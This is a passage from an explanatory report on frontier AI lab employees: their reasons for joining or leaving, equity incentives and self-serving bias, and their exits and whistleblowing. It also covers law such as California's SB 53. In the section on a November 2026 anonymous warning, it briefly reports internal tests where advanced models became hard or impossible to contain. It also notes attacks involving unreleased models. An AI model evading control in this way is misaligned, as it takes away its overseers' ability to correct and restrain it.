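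Working at an AI company can also change a worried engineer's views. Carlsmith admits that people easily absorb the views around them, and plans to keep talking to people outside Anthropic. Coxon chose Anthropic partly for its reputation on safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, but his concern had its most visible effect when he left.

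### Insiders can warn the public

Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed with the company that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. He can publish his other views on AI if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He still expects some pressure on what he writes from confidential information, colleagues and lack of time, and says that losing the ability to write what he wants would be a strong reason to leave.

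Coxon's resignation suggests that current employees can make a warning much more powerful by backing it. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his first post had 169 million views within five days, whereas Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 reached about 6 million. paddo thinks the difference came from senior people at the companies publicly agreeing with Coxon. We can't be sure from one comparison, and the Wall Street Journal's exclusive interview with Coxon, published 18 minutes before his thread, may also have drawn views. But it is harder to dismiss a former employee as bitter when Hubinger, who still works at the company, says he is right.

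Hubinger and the others spoke up after someone else had quit, which shows the weakness of this reason for staying. An insider who plans to raise the alarm at the critical moment may keep deciding that it hasn't come. The optimistic commenter thought that nobody had blown the whistle by 2024 because the models weren't dangerous yet, and he distinguished accelerating towards a distant cliff from continuing to accelerate near the edge. His opponent replied that waiting until AI systems could operate on their own would leave almost no safety margin. But Carlsmith points out that a company that warns of danger too often may lose its credibility. Choosing the right moment requires a rough idea of when models will become dangerous, which nobody has.

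An insider can also reassure the public without meaning to. Carlsmith acknowledges that joining Anthropic may make people trust it more than they should, and he wrote the essay partly to show how limited his endorsement is. But the essay is detailed, with 25 footnotes, so many people who hear that he took the job will never read his reasons.

### The case that safety work does harm

The commenter's opponent was Remmelt Ellen, whose post had started the discussion. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, gives four reasons to think that even safety researchers make things worse:

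1. **They can't catch up.** Engineers make models larger and connect them to more systems faster than researchers can find general ways to contain them.
2. **Safety work improves capabilities.** Methods for inspecting and aligning models also make better products, and research on a dangerous ability can inspire someone to build it.
3. **Companies change the job.** Under competitive pressure, managers can move researchers to work they never signed up for.
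4. **It makes the company look safe.** This helps it to recruit idealistic capability researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers.

A well-known example of the second reason is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers widely consider it an alignment technique, but it arguably also sped up the whole field by making models more useful. 80,000 Hours accepts this and still guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance, but notes that experts disagree strongly about which research does.

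Ellen's first reason counts against all safety research, not just work at these companies. If nobody can find a general way to contain advanced AI, safety research at a university will fail too, and the only option left is to stop the technology. Ellen does want people to restrict the companies. Someone who thinks alignment is hard but possible, though, can accept his other three reasons and still see a point in the research.

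How much the fourth reason matters depends on what the company does with the research. The company deserves some of the extra trust if it fixes or withholds a model because of its safety team's results, but if those results never change a decision, the team mostly serves to advertise the company.

The optimistic commenter replied that the companies would advertise their safety anyway, using less qualified and less worried researchers. Ellen rejects this version of the replaceability argument because he thinks that if career advisers and safety researchers all refused to endorse the companies, many more people would realise that the work was harmful. He would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" take the jobs. Their disagreement is about whether refusing could slow the companies. It is better to have careful people inside if superintelligence is coming regardless, but each one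 who takes a job there weakens any boycott that could delay it.

### What 80,000 Hours advises

In reply to Ellen's post, Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours wrote that working at these companies could be the best career step for some readers, even in jobs unrelated to safety. Later that year the organisation revised its advice, explaining that events since 2023 had made it more concerned about the companies (80,000 Hours and Arden Koehler, 2024).

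80,000 Hours' revised recommendation is "it's complicated". It still thinks some jobs in alignment, information security and safety policy are among the best available to people who suit them. Most other jobs at an AI company, including sales, fundraising and communications as well as building models, mainly make the company more successful and bring powerful AI closer. 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid those jobs unless they trust the company's leadership enough to "feel awesome" about helping it.

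It thinks that scaling up models probably accelerates AI more than any other technical job, so pretraining, which Coxon did, would be among the most important jobs to avoid. Fine-tuning finished models and building applications probably do less, though better products also attract investment that pays for the next model.

80,000 Hours allows for exceptions. Moving faster now might prevent a more sudden jump later, when computing power is more plentiful, and a responsible company that moves quickly might keep less careful ones out. Ellen had objected to an earlier version of the second argument because employees at every leading company could use it.

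For those who do join, the advice is mostly about being able to leave. They should have savings, keep friends whose income doesn't depend on the company, and regularly ask whether their work is still what they came to do. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try for other roles.

A more recent page, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, tells frontier company staff that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It gives three examples of people from OpenAI who used theirs. One is a group of current employees whose concerns about the company's political activities led to clarifications and commitments. The other two are former employees. Jade Leung is now at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project. Their examples show that people can use their experience at a frontier company after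 leaving it.

### What psychology adds

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they do. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and a colleague had students do boring tasks, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Students who got $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who got $20. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while the students who got $1 reduced their discomfort by coming to believe what they had said.

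A researcher who thinks their work might kill everyone can reduce the discomfort by quitting, by deciding that the risk is small, or by finding a reason why the work is necessary. If Coxon is right about his two employers, many people at OpenAI avoid the discomfort by not thinking hard about the danger, while people at Anthropic avoid it by believing that the work is necessary. The theory also predicts that people who joined for the mission will especially need to believe in it.

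Albert Bandura, another psychologist, studied moral disengagement, his term for the ways people avoid applying their moral standards to their own actions. Several of the mechanisms he described resemble statements about AI work, though each statement could also be a good reason, depending on the facts.

| Mechanism | Statement | When it would be a good reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification: the act serves a higher purpose | Anthropic's staff must build it because no one else will act responsibly (Coxon's account) | Anthropic really would be safer than whoever led without it |
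| Advantageous comparison: others are worse | Carlsmith feels better about Anthropic's attitude to safety than its competitors' | The difference is large enough to affect the outcome |
| Diffusion of responsibility: many people are involved | Somebody else would have done it (Hinton) | The next person would have done the same work equally well |
| Minimising the consequences | One more researcher adds 1/6,000 (the anonymous adviser) | The harm is small in absolute terms, as well as a small share |
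| Euphemism | Executives choose words that sound sensible to the press (Coxon's account) | The milder words are more accurate |

Coxon has noticed something like this comparison in the industry. He told Axios that the industry sometimes shows "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which people can use to justify pushing ahead, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

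Bandura's theory fits less well in other ways. He described how people dehumanise or blame their victims, but researchers who fear extinction expect that they would be among the victims. Carlsmith also avoids euphemisms, saying that everyone who joins Anthropic should face the possibility that it will help cause human extinction. That doesn't show he was right to join, but it gives little reason to think he has stopped applying his moral standards to himself.

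### What studies of practitioners found

Some people stay without an elaborate justification because they see no way to act on their concerns. In *It's about power* (2023), David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns in software work. Participants came from five continents, and some worked for non-profits, contractors or companies outside the technology industry. Their concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their whole industry should exist, and included military uses, surveillance, privacy and advertising.

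Widder and colleagues found that insecure personal circumstances and employers' incentives limited what people could do about their concerns. Even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve theirs. The participants weren't a representative sample, and few frontier AI researchers are in as insecure a position as an ordinary contractor, because other companies are eager to hire them. But employers' incentives limit these researchers too, since even one who is rich and in demand may have no say over when a model is released.

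In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined four parts of the AI safety community: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these parts reinforce one another and spread a shared set of moral convictions and beliefs about AI. The study is an interpretation of how the community works, so it doesn't show how many people joined a company because of the community's influence.

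Carlsmith's own career shows how close the connections are. He studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is the largest funder of the career adviser 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours recommends his essay to people considering the same choice. It also discloses that Coefficient Giving's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Someone who asks this community whether to join Anthropic may hear much the same arguments from several people and mistake them for independent opinions. They may also hear the case against joining from Ellen, who made it on the community's own forums.

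None of this shows that the people who stay are wrong. If Carlsmith's work makes a catastrophe less likely, it does so regardless of why he took the job. Psychology gives outsiders a reason to put less weight on insiders' confidence, but not a way to judge whether the insiders' arguments are sound. It can explain the beliefs of people who leave just as easily, since someone who has given up a promising career also has a strong reason to believe that leaving was necessary.

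Carlsmith published his views on AI risk before he joined Anthropic, so readers can at least compare them with what he writes later and see whether working there has changed his mind. He won't promise to keep the same views, because his new colleagues might turn out to be right. If he becomes much less worried, readers can ask what new evidence persuaded him.

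## How much do pay and shares affect what researchers believe and say?

About half of Anthropic's employees probably held shares or options worth more than $10 million when the company listed on the stock market in November 2026. With that much money at stake, a researcher may find it easier to believe that the company's work is justified. Researchers may also keep their worries to themselves, or stay in a job they would otherwise leave. Nobody appears to have measured any of these effects at an AI company.

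### How the companies pay

Frontier companies pay researchers in salary and equity. The equity is usually either options, which give the right to buy shares later at a fixed "exercise price", or restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. It vests gradually, commonly over four years, and employees who leave lose whatever hasn't vested. At Anthropic, none vests in the first six months, Coxon told Axios.

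Early employees often earn less from salary than from shares. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026) describes a May 2024 advertisement for an administrative job managing calendars and expenses. The advertisement offered $140,000 to $190,000 a year and called equity "a major component of the total compensation". Options granted that year had an average exercise price of $1.30. At the listing price of $83 a share, 10,000 of them would have been worth $817,000.

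Offers to sought-after researchers can be far larger. In June 2025, Altman claimed that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff $100 million signing bonuses. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few people in leadership roles had received offers that large. Neither man was neutral, since their companies were competing for the same people.

Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so AI companies have arranged occasional sales for their staff. In 2025 Anthropic let staff with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million per person, at a valuation of $61.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. By February 2026 it was arranging a sale of $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of about $350 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks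 off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*. OpenAI's 2025 sale came to $6.6 billion, at a valuation of $500 billion. These sales made some researchers rich before either company went public.

Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing price. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reports that CNBC calculated employees' share at about $232 billion, an average of $44 million each. A few hundred very large holdings raise the average. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that about 5,100 of the 5,300 employees held more than $1 million, 2,800 more than $10 million and 600 more than $100 million.

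Another firm, Sacra, estimates that only about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million, but it counted only vested equity and assumed a slightly lower valuation. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four-fifths of its staff had joined since then, and for many of them most of their equity hadn't vested yet. Both estimates could therefore be roughly right, though they come from models and Anthropic hasn't published individual holdings.

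Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. For later sales, most must set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that the founders must keep most of their stock for a year. These rules make insider trading harder, but they also mean that a researcher who becomes alarmed about a model will still have money tied up in the company for months.

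### What a researcher loses by leaving

In a hypothetical example, a researcher receives options on 200,000 shares with an exercise price of $3, and a quarter of them vest each year. After three years, 150,000 have vested and 50,000 haven't. If the share price is then $83, each option is worth $80, so her vested options are worth $12 million and she would forfeit $4 million if she left then. If her salary is $400,000, the forfeited $4 million equals ten years' salary.

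A colleague in the same job who joined later might have options with an exercise price of $70. They would be worth $13 each, so he would lose only $650,000 by giving up the same number.

The researcher would keep her $12 million in shares if she left, so they give her no reason to stay. But until she sells them, she has a financial reason to want the company to do well, even after she leaves. If she publicly criticised the company and its share price fell by 10%, she would lose about $1.2 million.

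### Bias, silence and selection

Money can change what people believe, stop them from saying it, or change who works at the company. All three can look the same from outside, because in each case few employees warn the public, but private evidence could help distinguish them.

| Effect | What happens | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Owning shares makes a researcher see less danger, or more reason to keep building | Researchers' views change as their holdings grow, even when they answer anonymously |
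| Silence | The researcher is just as worried but says less | Anonymous answers are more worried than signed ones |
| Selection | Nobody changes their mind, but people with certain views are more likely to join or stay | People who leave or turn down offers have different views from those who stay |

Coxon claims that executives admit to more fear in private than in the press, which is some evidence that they hold back in public. But people can soften their language for reasons other than money, such as not wanting to sound foolish. Hubinger and Marks also spoke openly while working at Anthropic, so whatever keeps some people quiet doesn't stop everyone from speaking.

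The evidence on selection is weaker. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they could lose by leaving, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. But people also stay because they like their work, and Benson's company trades in shares like theirs.

Selection can also make a company's staff more worried. If unvested shares keep worried researchers from resigning, the company will employ more of them than it otherwise would. But high pay may attract people who care little about the mission, which would make the staff less worried on average.

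### Experiments on self-serving belief

The best evidence that money biases belief comes from experiments on bargaining. In one series, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same file on a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each privately guessed what a judge had awarded and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The pair then tried to agree on a settlement, and delay cost them both money.

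The students playing the motorcyclist guessed higher awards than those playing the driver, although everyone had read the same file. When students learned their roles before reading it, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards. Babcock and Loewenstein review this work in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) and conclude that the bias arises because people who know which side they are on give more weight to the facts that help them.

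*Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) had earlier found a similar bias in judgments of fairness. In its experiments, people negotiated under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money, and each side's idea of a fair outcome leaned towards its own interest.

Babcock and Loewenstein also studied teachers' pay negotiations in Pennsylvania, because students playing for small sums may not behave like professionals with real money at stake. Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* describes how they wrote to the presidents of all the school boards and the heads of the teachers' unions there. When both sides were asked which nearby districts were comparable to theirs, union leaders tended to name districts with higher salaries than the ones school boards named. Both sides were biased even though they negotiated over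 pay as part of their jobs.

A researcher who already owns shares when she reads about alignment is like a student who knew which side she was on before reading the case file. The evidence about AI risk is more ambiguous than the evidence in a lawsuit, which leaves more room for bias. In a negotiation, the other side challenges a biased view, but colleagues who own the same shares may all be biased in the same direction.

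But we can't infer from the experiments how far owning shares would move someone's estimate of the risk of extinction. An AI researcher has a much stronger reason to be accurate than a student hoping for a small bonus, because a catastrophe could kill her and make her shares worthless. If bias lowered her estimate from 15% to 10%, she would still think the work was extremely dangerous.

Bias may matter more for the belief that Anthropic makes a catastrophe less likely. That belief depends on guesses about what rivals would do, which hardly anyone can check. Someone with $10 million in Anthropic shares has a strong financial motive to believe those guesses.

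Babcock and Loewenstein also report that bargainers can become less biased. In one experiment, some students had to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the other pairs. Carlsmith did something similar when he wrote out the case against joining Anthropic, which is a reason to trust his judgment somewhat more than that of a colleague who hasn't done the same.

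Anthropic's founders also took the possibility of bias seriously. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company can generally choose the majority of its board. Requiring trustees to have no financial interest would make little sense unless owning shares affected people's judgment.

### People who gave up the money

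Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising the company. He expected to lose his vested shares, which he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth, though OpenAI later let him keep them. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

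Kokotajlo's choice is the stronger evidence, because he was prepared to lose most of what his family already had. Coxon gave up shares he hadn't yet earned, and as a recent hire he probably had much less to gain than someone who joined in 2023. He also still owned shares in OpenAI, so he could more easily afford to leave. But he accused OpenAI, too, of acting irresponsibly, which could only lower the value of those shares.

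Both cases show that money doesn't control everyone. But they are weak evidence about the average researcher, because people who stay for their shares rarely say so.

Marks's impression that concern rises with seniority is also evidence against a strong bias, if senior people own the most shares. But Benson says that joining early matters more than being senior, so a junior employee hired in 2023 may own more than a senior one hired in 2026. Senior staff may also have been more worried to begin with, so they could still be the most worried employees even if owning shares had reduced their concern.

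The large gap in share value between early and late hires could help researchers isolate the effect of shares. Anthropic could anonymously survey people who do the same job but joined a year or two apart, and ask about both the risk and whether the company reduces it. The comparison would be imperfect because early hires chose a smaller company and may have cared more about its mission. Surveying the same people before and after their shares rose sharply would have been better. No known study has done either, so nobody can say how much of the staff's confidence in Anthropic comes from the evidence and how much from their shares.

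### Giving the money away

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a stake worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. They would keep $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that about half of the employees take part in a scheme in which the company matches their donations of shares.

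According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, people hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, and Anthropic adds one share for each.

An early employee with $10 million in vested shares who pledges half of them keeps $5 million and directs $20 million to charity. If the share price then rises by 10%, she gains $500,000 instead of $1 million, but her charities gain $2 million if they still hold the shares. Whether she now has more reason to want the price to rise depends on how much she cares about those charities.

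Let v be the value she puts on a dollar for charity compared with a dollar for herself, and m the number of shares the company adds for each one she gives. Each dollar of shares she pledges gives her charities 1 + m dollars, so the pledge strengthens her interest in the share price if:

**v > 1/(1 + m)**

For early employees, m is 3, so the pledge strengthens an employee's incentive if she values a charity's dollar at more than 25 cents of her own. The threshold is 50 cents for later hires and a full dollar for a founder whose gifts aren't matched. The same condition determines whether pledging is worthwhile to the donor. So people who pledge because they care about the causes end up with more reason to want the company to succeed, while those who pledge mainly for their reputation may end up with less.

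A pledge can also keep the incentive strong when personal wealth no longer matters much. A founder with $4 billion can hardly live better with $5 billion, but could donate the extra billion to pay for a great deal of medicine. The pledge also gives the founder a moral reason to want a higher share price, which is easier to defend to oneself than greed.

Someone who cares that much about strangers should also care about the risk to them. The founders' entire pledge of $112 billion would save about 22 million people if saving a life costs about $5,000, a rough figure for very effective charities. Adding 0.3 percentage points to the chance of human extinction would kill 24 million people in expectation, so the pledge would not justify even that small an increase in risk.

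The pledges may not all turn into donations. KSL quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

Anthropic itself has also committed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Counting the founders' and employees' pledges, about 20% of Anthropic's shares would go to public purposes.

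This could give outsiders an interest in Anthropic's success too. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, set up Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety work as well as global health and animal welfare. The couple moved their stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. Any charity that depends on Anthropic shares will have more to spend if the company does well, and a safety organisation hoping for donations from Anthropic's staff may hesitate to criticise it.

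## What can a worried employee do, and what has it changed?

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation getting worse by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and objecting, which he called voice. Worried AI researchers have done both. They have won better terms for people who leave and some legal protection for people who speak up, but there is much less evidence that they have changed what the companies build.

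Managers listen more carefully to an employee who might leave, but one who has left can no longer object in meetings. The threat of leaving is strongest when many people make it together. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned, and he returned within five days. The employees wanted Altman back and were not asking the company to slow down. No group of comparable size has made the same threat over safety.

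### Where an objection can go

An employee who thinks a model is dangerous will usually start with a manager or the safety team. The safety team can test the model and recommend a delay, but executives decide whether to follow the advice, and they control the team's budget and computing power. A board can overrule the executives if it hears about the problem in time. But its legal power to dismiss the chief executive may be of little use if staff and investors won't accept the dismissal, as OpenAI's directors discovered in 2023.

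Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to let certain employees report catastrophic risks anonymously within the company. The law, as published by FindLaw, requires the company to update the employee every month. The company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing. This makes it harder for a manager to suppress a concern, but monthly updates are too slow for an employee worried about next week's release.

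Outside the company, a regulator can investigate, but only if it has authority over the problem. A journalist can reach the public and keep a source's name secret, though the source may be breaking a confidentiality agreement. Resigning attracts attention and removes the fear of dismissal, but it also ends the employee's access to new models, so what they know soon goes out of date.

Some employees object publicly, under their own names, without quitting. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until new safety rules were in place. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, supported the bill, saying "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at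 Google DeepMind, also supported it, in a personal capacity. Both men were asking lawmakers to forbid something their employers might build, though the bill had little chance of passing in that Congress.

The main cases since 2024 have had quite different results:

| Date | Who objected | What they wanted | Company response | Visible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo and other former OpenAI staff | Freedom to criticise OpenAI without losing vested shares | Apologised and withdrew the terms | Most former staff could speak freely |
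| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI | Higher priority for safety | Altman agreed there was more to do | OpenAI closed Leike's team |
| June 2024 | 13 current and former staff of AI companies | Protection for people who warn about risks | OpenAI pointed to its existing hotline | Later laws and bills addressed part of the complaint |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | No specific change | No known concession | Press attention |
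| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | A different way to pay for ChatGPT | No known concession | Press attention |
| November 2026 | Anonymous staff at OpenAI and Anthropic | Some wanted models kept private, others an end to training | Both companies said they might slow down | Calls for action in Congress |

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, according to a summary by the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper that Willison (2024) reproduces.

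Business Insider reported that a California employment lawyer called the threat to take back vested shares "egregious and unusual". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo had nearly $2 million at stake when he refused to sign.

Vox published the story on 17 May. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision, though he should have. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his apology. Vox then published the April 2023 documents that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity. Altman had signed these documents, which gave the company sweeping powers. His signature makes it harder to accept that he didn't know about the provision, though it doesn't prove that he read every clause.

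On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. A spokesperson said the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now", according to CNBC. Quartz reported that OpenAI also dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says the release covered a majority of past employees.

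This is the clearest documented success, and it came within six days of the terms becoming public. The demand was specific, and OpenAI could meet it by giving up almost nothing. Refusing would have hurt recruiting, because any researcher considering a job there, worried about AI or not, had a reason to ask whether vested shares were really theirs. Delaying a model would require a company to give up much more, and refusing to delay one would not put off as many recruits.

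### Leike and the Superalignment team

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in 2023 to find a way to control AI much more capable than people. Both left on 14 May 2024, days before the exit terms became public. Sutskever said little about his reasons, according to RetailWire's *Sam Altman Reponds to Employee Equity Issues* (2024). Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

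Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. But the company disbanded the team and moved its work into other research groups, and Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month.

Moving safety researchers into other groups can help because they then work alongside the people who build the models. But it also leaves the company without a leader whose main job is long-term alignment and who can defend a budget for it. Leike's team was already in trouble because it couldn't get the computing power it had been promised, so his departure may not have caused its closure. But his resignation didn't bring his colleagues more resources.

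### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them stayed anonymous. The Hill reports that they asked companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and to stop making agreements that forbid criticism over risks. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent organisation.

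The signatories argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold these companies to account. Confidentiality agreements let employees raise their concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring the problem. Whistleblower laws wouldn't help much, because they mostly cover illegal conduct and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

Lawmakers have since taken up some of the employees' concerns. California's anonymous reporting channel resembles one of the letter's demands, although reports go only to the company's own leaders. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a statement from Senator Grassley's office backing a federal bill, cites AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements. These efforts can't be credited to the letter alone, since the exit agreements had already embarrassed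 OpenAI. But the employees identified a specific gap in the law for legislators to fix.

### The departures of early 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but other employees who see the timing may still decide it is safer to keep quiet.

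The following month Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. He left partly to write poetry about "the place we find ourselves", according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*. He didn't ask Anthropic to change a particular policy.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week. In an essay for the New York Times, she objected to advertising in ChatGPT because people tell the chatbot private things that advertisers could exploit. She proposed other ways to pay for the service. She was objecting to a business model on ethical grounds, not warning about extinction, although news reports often grouped the two resignations.

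Axios also reported that OpenAI had dismantled its mission alignment team, which was meant to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. Axios said most people at these companies still expected to steer the technology without serious harm. But some who stayed were alarmed, including Hieu Pham, then at OpenAI, who wrote that he finally felt "the existential threat that AI is posing".

Coxon's resignation in September had more visible political effects. Alarm about AI grew afterward, while senators were negotiating a bill that would make developers show they were taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The negotiations don't show that Coxon changed the bill, and President Trump suggested he wouldn't sign new rules anyway.

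### The anonymous warning of November 2026

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates.

The sources said both companies had models far more powerful than those they had released. Recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, although the models were not yet better than people at virtually everything. In internal tests, the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control, and researchers hadn't found a technical solution for the most advanced ones.

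Some insiders believed the problem was fixable, while others doubted it and wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Another proposal was to keep the most capable models inside the companies and give customers access only through products for areas such as science and mathematics. Researchers and other employees feared that executives would put profits before safety, and several said executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

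An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow down releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the hardest safety work was still ahead and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The company had already delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow more security work.

Anthropic also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is a good objection to the third proposal. Unreleased models were responsible for the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, so a ban on public releases would not have prevented it. Keeping models private would make them harder for criminals to misuse, but only the few companies that own them would have access to their full abilities.

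A report based on anonymous sources like this one can't establish how common the fears are. Some of the sources worked at neither company, and even if all of them worked at Anthropic, they would be only about one in 200 of its 5,300 employees. They might be the people who know the new models best, or the ones most eager to talk to a journalist. Readers can't check which models each source had seen, or whether several of them were repeating the same colleague's account. They also can't compare the claims with test results, because the companies haven't published full results for unreleased models.

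The report is better evidence that a serious debate is taking place. More than two dozen sources are harder to dismiss than one, and neither company denied in its published reply that staff were having this debate. The replies left the main question open, since a company that says it "may slow down" hasn't said what would make it do so.

Politicians responded quickly. Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called waiting until the following year to act "absolutely indefensible", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price in early trading the same day, though other news could explain the fall.

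### When the danger is not yet illegal

Suppose an engineer believes that training the next model carries a 5% chance of losing control of it, but her employer has followed every rule. California's general whistleblower law would probably not protect her, because it covers employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law. Most other states have similar limits, but New York also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

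No general federal law would protect a worried employee at an AI company. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of dangers as well as crimes, but only for government employees. Private employees are covered by separate laws for particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as financial fraud. Congress passed important ones after the Enron scandal and the 2008 financial crisis. If it waits for a similar disaster in AI, the protection may come too late to be useful.

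California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly closes the gap for companies that train the largest models. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two levels of protection:

1. **All employees** can report violations of SB 53 itself. For example, a company breaks the law if it makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk, fails to report a critical safety incident or doesn't follow its own published safety framework.
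2. **"Covered" employees**, whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken a law.

The first level gives a company's promises some legal force, because an employee who knows that a published framework is a sham can report it to the state's attorney general. The second is closer to what the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted, but it is narrow. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The AI must also do one of a few listed things, such as help make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

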